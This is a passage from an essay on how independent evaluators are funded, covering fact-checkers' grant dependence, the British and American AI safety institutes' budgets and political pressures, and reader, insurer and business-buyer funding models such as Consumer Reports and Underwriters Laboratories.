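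Foundations usually end their support by declining to renew a grant. If a foundation is equally likely to change its mind at any point in the grant, a checker with a one-year grant will have an average of six months of funding left when it does, and one with a three-year grant will have 18 months. Long grants would be especially valuable to Epoch AI, which relies heavily on one foundation.

A long grant helps only if the sponsor can pay and keeps its word. Money already received is safer than a promise, though the FTX case shows that it may not be secure either. American bankruptcy law generally lets an estate recover fraudulent transfers from the previous two years, and sometimes from longer ago. A cautious checker could leave a large gift from a new, little-known company unspent for that long, but few small organisations could afford to.

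Having several funders also helps less than you would expect from their number, because the funders that stay will have more applicants. In Sabet and Abbott's survey, 48% of respondents said that support from other international donors fell in 2025, and 22% said it rose. One interviewee described the competition for what remained as a "hunger games".

If the hypothetical fact-checker with five equal sponsors lost one of them and the rest paid as before, its $100,000 in reserves would last 15 months. If the other four also cut their $80,000 grants by 20%, its annual income would fall to $256,000, its monthly shortfall would rise to $12,000, and the reserves would last just over eight months.

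### The British and American AI institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test new models. The institutes have differed in budget and political support.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (2026) |
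| Annual budget | About £66 million (2025) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) |
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce |
| Legal footing | No statute by the end of 2025 | Bill passed a House committee in June 2026 |

At recent exchange rates, the British budget is almost nine times the American one. A Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Labour changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name, gave it more work on crime and national security, and removed part of its remit, saying it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute has no statute of its own, so ministers could also take away its independence or its budget by an ordinary decision.

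The American institute had a harder time. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the executive order that had guided its early work. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI and told it to focus on national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months and that the head of CAISI's parent agency took over temporarily.

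By November the US centre for AI safety still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement does not necessarily change any results, but outsiders will find it harder to know who decides what the centre tests and publishes.

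The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the centre a firmer basis by establishing it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee unanimously approved the bill, which authorises $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The White House's science director had already told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

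The bill would make the centre harder to abolish, since a later Congress would have to change the law. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to approve the money each year. An administration could also leave the director's post empty or move the staff to other work. A new government can therefore weaken a public evaluator considerably without closing it.

### Government pressure on findings

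Governments can pay for work that foundations can't, such as testing whether a model knows classified facts about weapons, but they also have preferences about what evaluators find. In September 2025 the American centre reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were less capable than leading American ones and easier to hijack. Lutnick presented the results as evidence of American dominance in AI. The findings may well be right, and other testers had also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak. But the centre would probably find it harder to publish an equally critical report on an American company that the administration wanted to promote.

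The British institute has a similar conflict, because its department also tries to attract investment from AI companies. The government announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on the same day it changed the institute's name. The institute has still found serious faults, as it did in GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its independence would be easier to judge if it published its results on a fixed timetable, whether or not ministers liked them.

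In the IFCN's survey, 29.2% of organisations said that government authorities had pressured, restricted or interfered with them in 2025, although none of the respondents described itself as government-affiliated. A government that paid a fact-checker could also pressure it by threatening to cut its funding.

### What readers pay

Readers don't have the conflicts of interest that AI companies and politicians do, but they pay very little. Donations and memberships averaged 8.9% of fact-checkers' revenue in 2024, according to the International Fact-Checking Network, and roughly 5% in 2025. If these averages cover only organisations that received such income, the share across the whole field is lower. In 2025, 96.4% of organisations put none of their fact-checks behind a paywall, which helps corrections spread but gives readers little reason to pay.

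Jacobson describes research by Peter Erdelyi, a Hungarian media executive, on 20 organisations that work on fact-checking and misinformation. Erdelyi found that "only two or three survive on donations alone", and two of those were developing products to sell. Most of the successful organisations sold something to consumers or businesses.

Snopes, an American fact-checking site, has relied mainly on advertising and reader contributions since it left Facebook's programme in February 2019. In 2017, when a dispute with a contractor cut off its advertising income, an emergency appeal raised more than $500,000 from readers within days. Getting people to pay every month is much harder than raising money in an emergency.

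The Washington Post paid for its Fact Checker column from its own budget, which came from subscribers, advertisers and a rich owner, so the column didn't depend on Meta. The column's writer, Glenn Kessler, accepted a redundancy offer in July 2025, and the Post then dropped it after almost 20 years, according to the Reporters' Lab.

AI evaluators would probably raise even less from ordinary readers. LessWrong gets about 20 million page views a year and costs more than $1 million a year to run, but Lightcone estimates that advertising would bring in about $2 per thousand views, or $40,000 a year. An evaluator with AVERI's planned budget of $6.5 million a year would need 130,000 people to pay $50 each. A few rich donors mattered far more than a large readership when Lightcone was rescued in 2023. The larger gifts included $1 million each from the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin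 and Jed McCaleb.

### Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports shows that readers can fund expensive testing for decades. The American non-profit began in 1936 as Consumers Union. It takes no advertising and buys the cars, washing machines and other products it tests from ordinary shops, without telling the manufacturers. Most of its income has come from subscriptions, supplemented by donations and grants. It also earns commissions when readers buy products through links on its website, which gives it a small financial interest in sales.

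Consumers Union has survived strong opposition. In 1939 a congressional committee accused it of being a communist front. In 1996 the car maker Suzuki sued over a report that its Samurai rolled over too easily. The case lasted until 2004, when they settled and Consumers Union paid nothing. A small evaluator might have run out of money long before then, even if its findings were sound.

Independence from manufacturers doesn't guarantee accuracy. In January 2007 Consumer Reports said that most of the infant car seats it had tested failed in crashes. It withdrew the article within two weeks, because an outside laboratory had simulated much faster side impacts than intended.

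Someone about to spend $30,000 on a car can easily justify a subscription that helps them choose well. Hospitals and law firms might likewise pay for advice on which AI model to use. They have less reason to pay for a test of whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, because everyone would benefit from the test whether they paid or not. An evaluator also can't buy an unreleased model the way Consumer Reports can buy any car on the market.

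### Insurers and business buyers

Insurers have supported outside testing before. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, set up a laboratory in Chicago with money from fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical equipment was likely to start fires. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Retailers, building inspectors and insurers came to expect its mark on products, and manufacturers paid for the tests. UL's commercial arm, UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024 and had revenue of about $2.9 billion that year.

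UL began with insurers' money but came to depend on fees from the companies it checked. Insurers and buyers can make those companies pay for testing by demanding it, but the conflict of interest remains. UL tests many products against detailed published standards, so a manufacturer can't easily negotiate over what counts as a pass.

Something similar has begun in AI. In November 2024 Amazon's cloud business announced that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Anthropic announced its own certification in January 2025. Both used an outside auditor, Schellman. Certificates help companies sell to large businesses, which often ask suppliers for evidence of good controls. These are real purchases of AI assurance, but the buyer is the company being audited. The standard also concerns management procedures, so a certificate doesn't show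 that a particular model is safe.

Some insurers sell cover for AI failures and examine a system before they insure it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has done this since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when AI tools perform badly. Little public information exists about how many customers have bought such policies. The policies mainly cover ordinary commercial losses, such as the cost of a chatbot's bad advice, rather than the catastrophic risks that METR and Apollo Research study.

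By contrast, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurers that exclude these claims have little reason to pay outside evaluators to measure the risk.

Kahn reports that Brundage has had many conversations with insurers and expects them and large business customers to demand audits. Brundage also thinks investors might want audits, particularly if labs go public and risk lawsuits after an accident. These predictions are reasonable, but the known customers for tests of the most capable models are still mostly the labs themselves. The AI Underwriting Company's gift to AVERI was not payment for an audit.

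Even if insurers become regular buyers, they will care most about losses they would have to cover. Suppose an insurer covers a lab for up to $100 million. An accident that causes $10 billion in damage would cost the insurer no more than one that causes $100 million. The insurer might therefore pay for a good audit of common faults but have little financial reason to pay for research on the worst ones.
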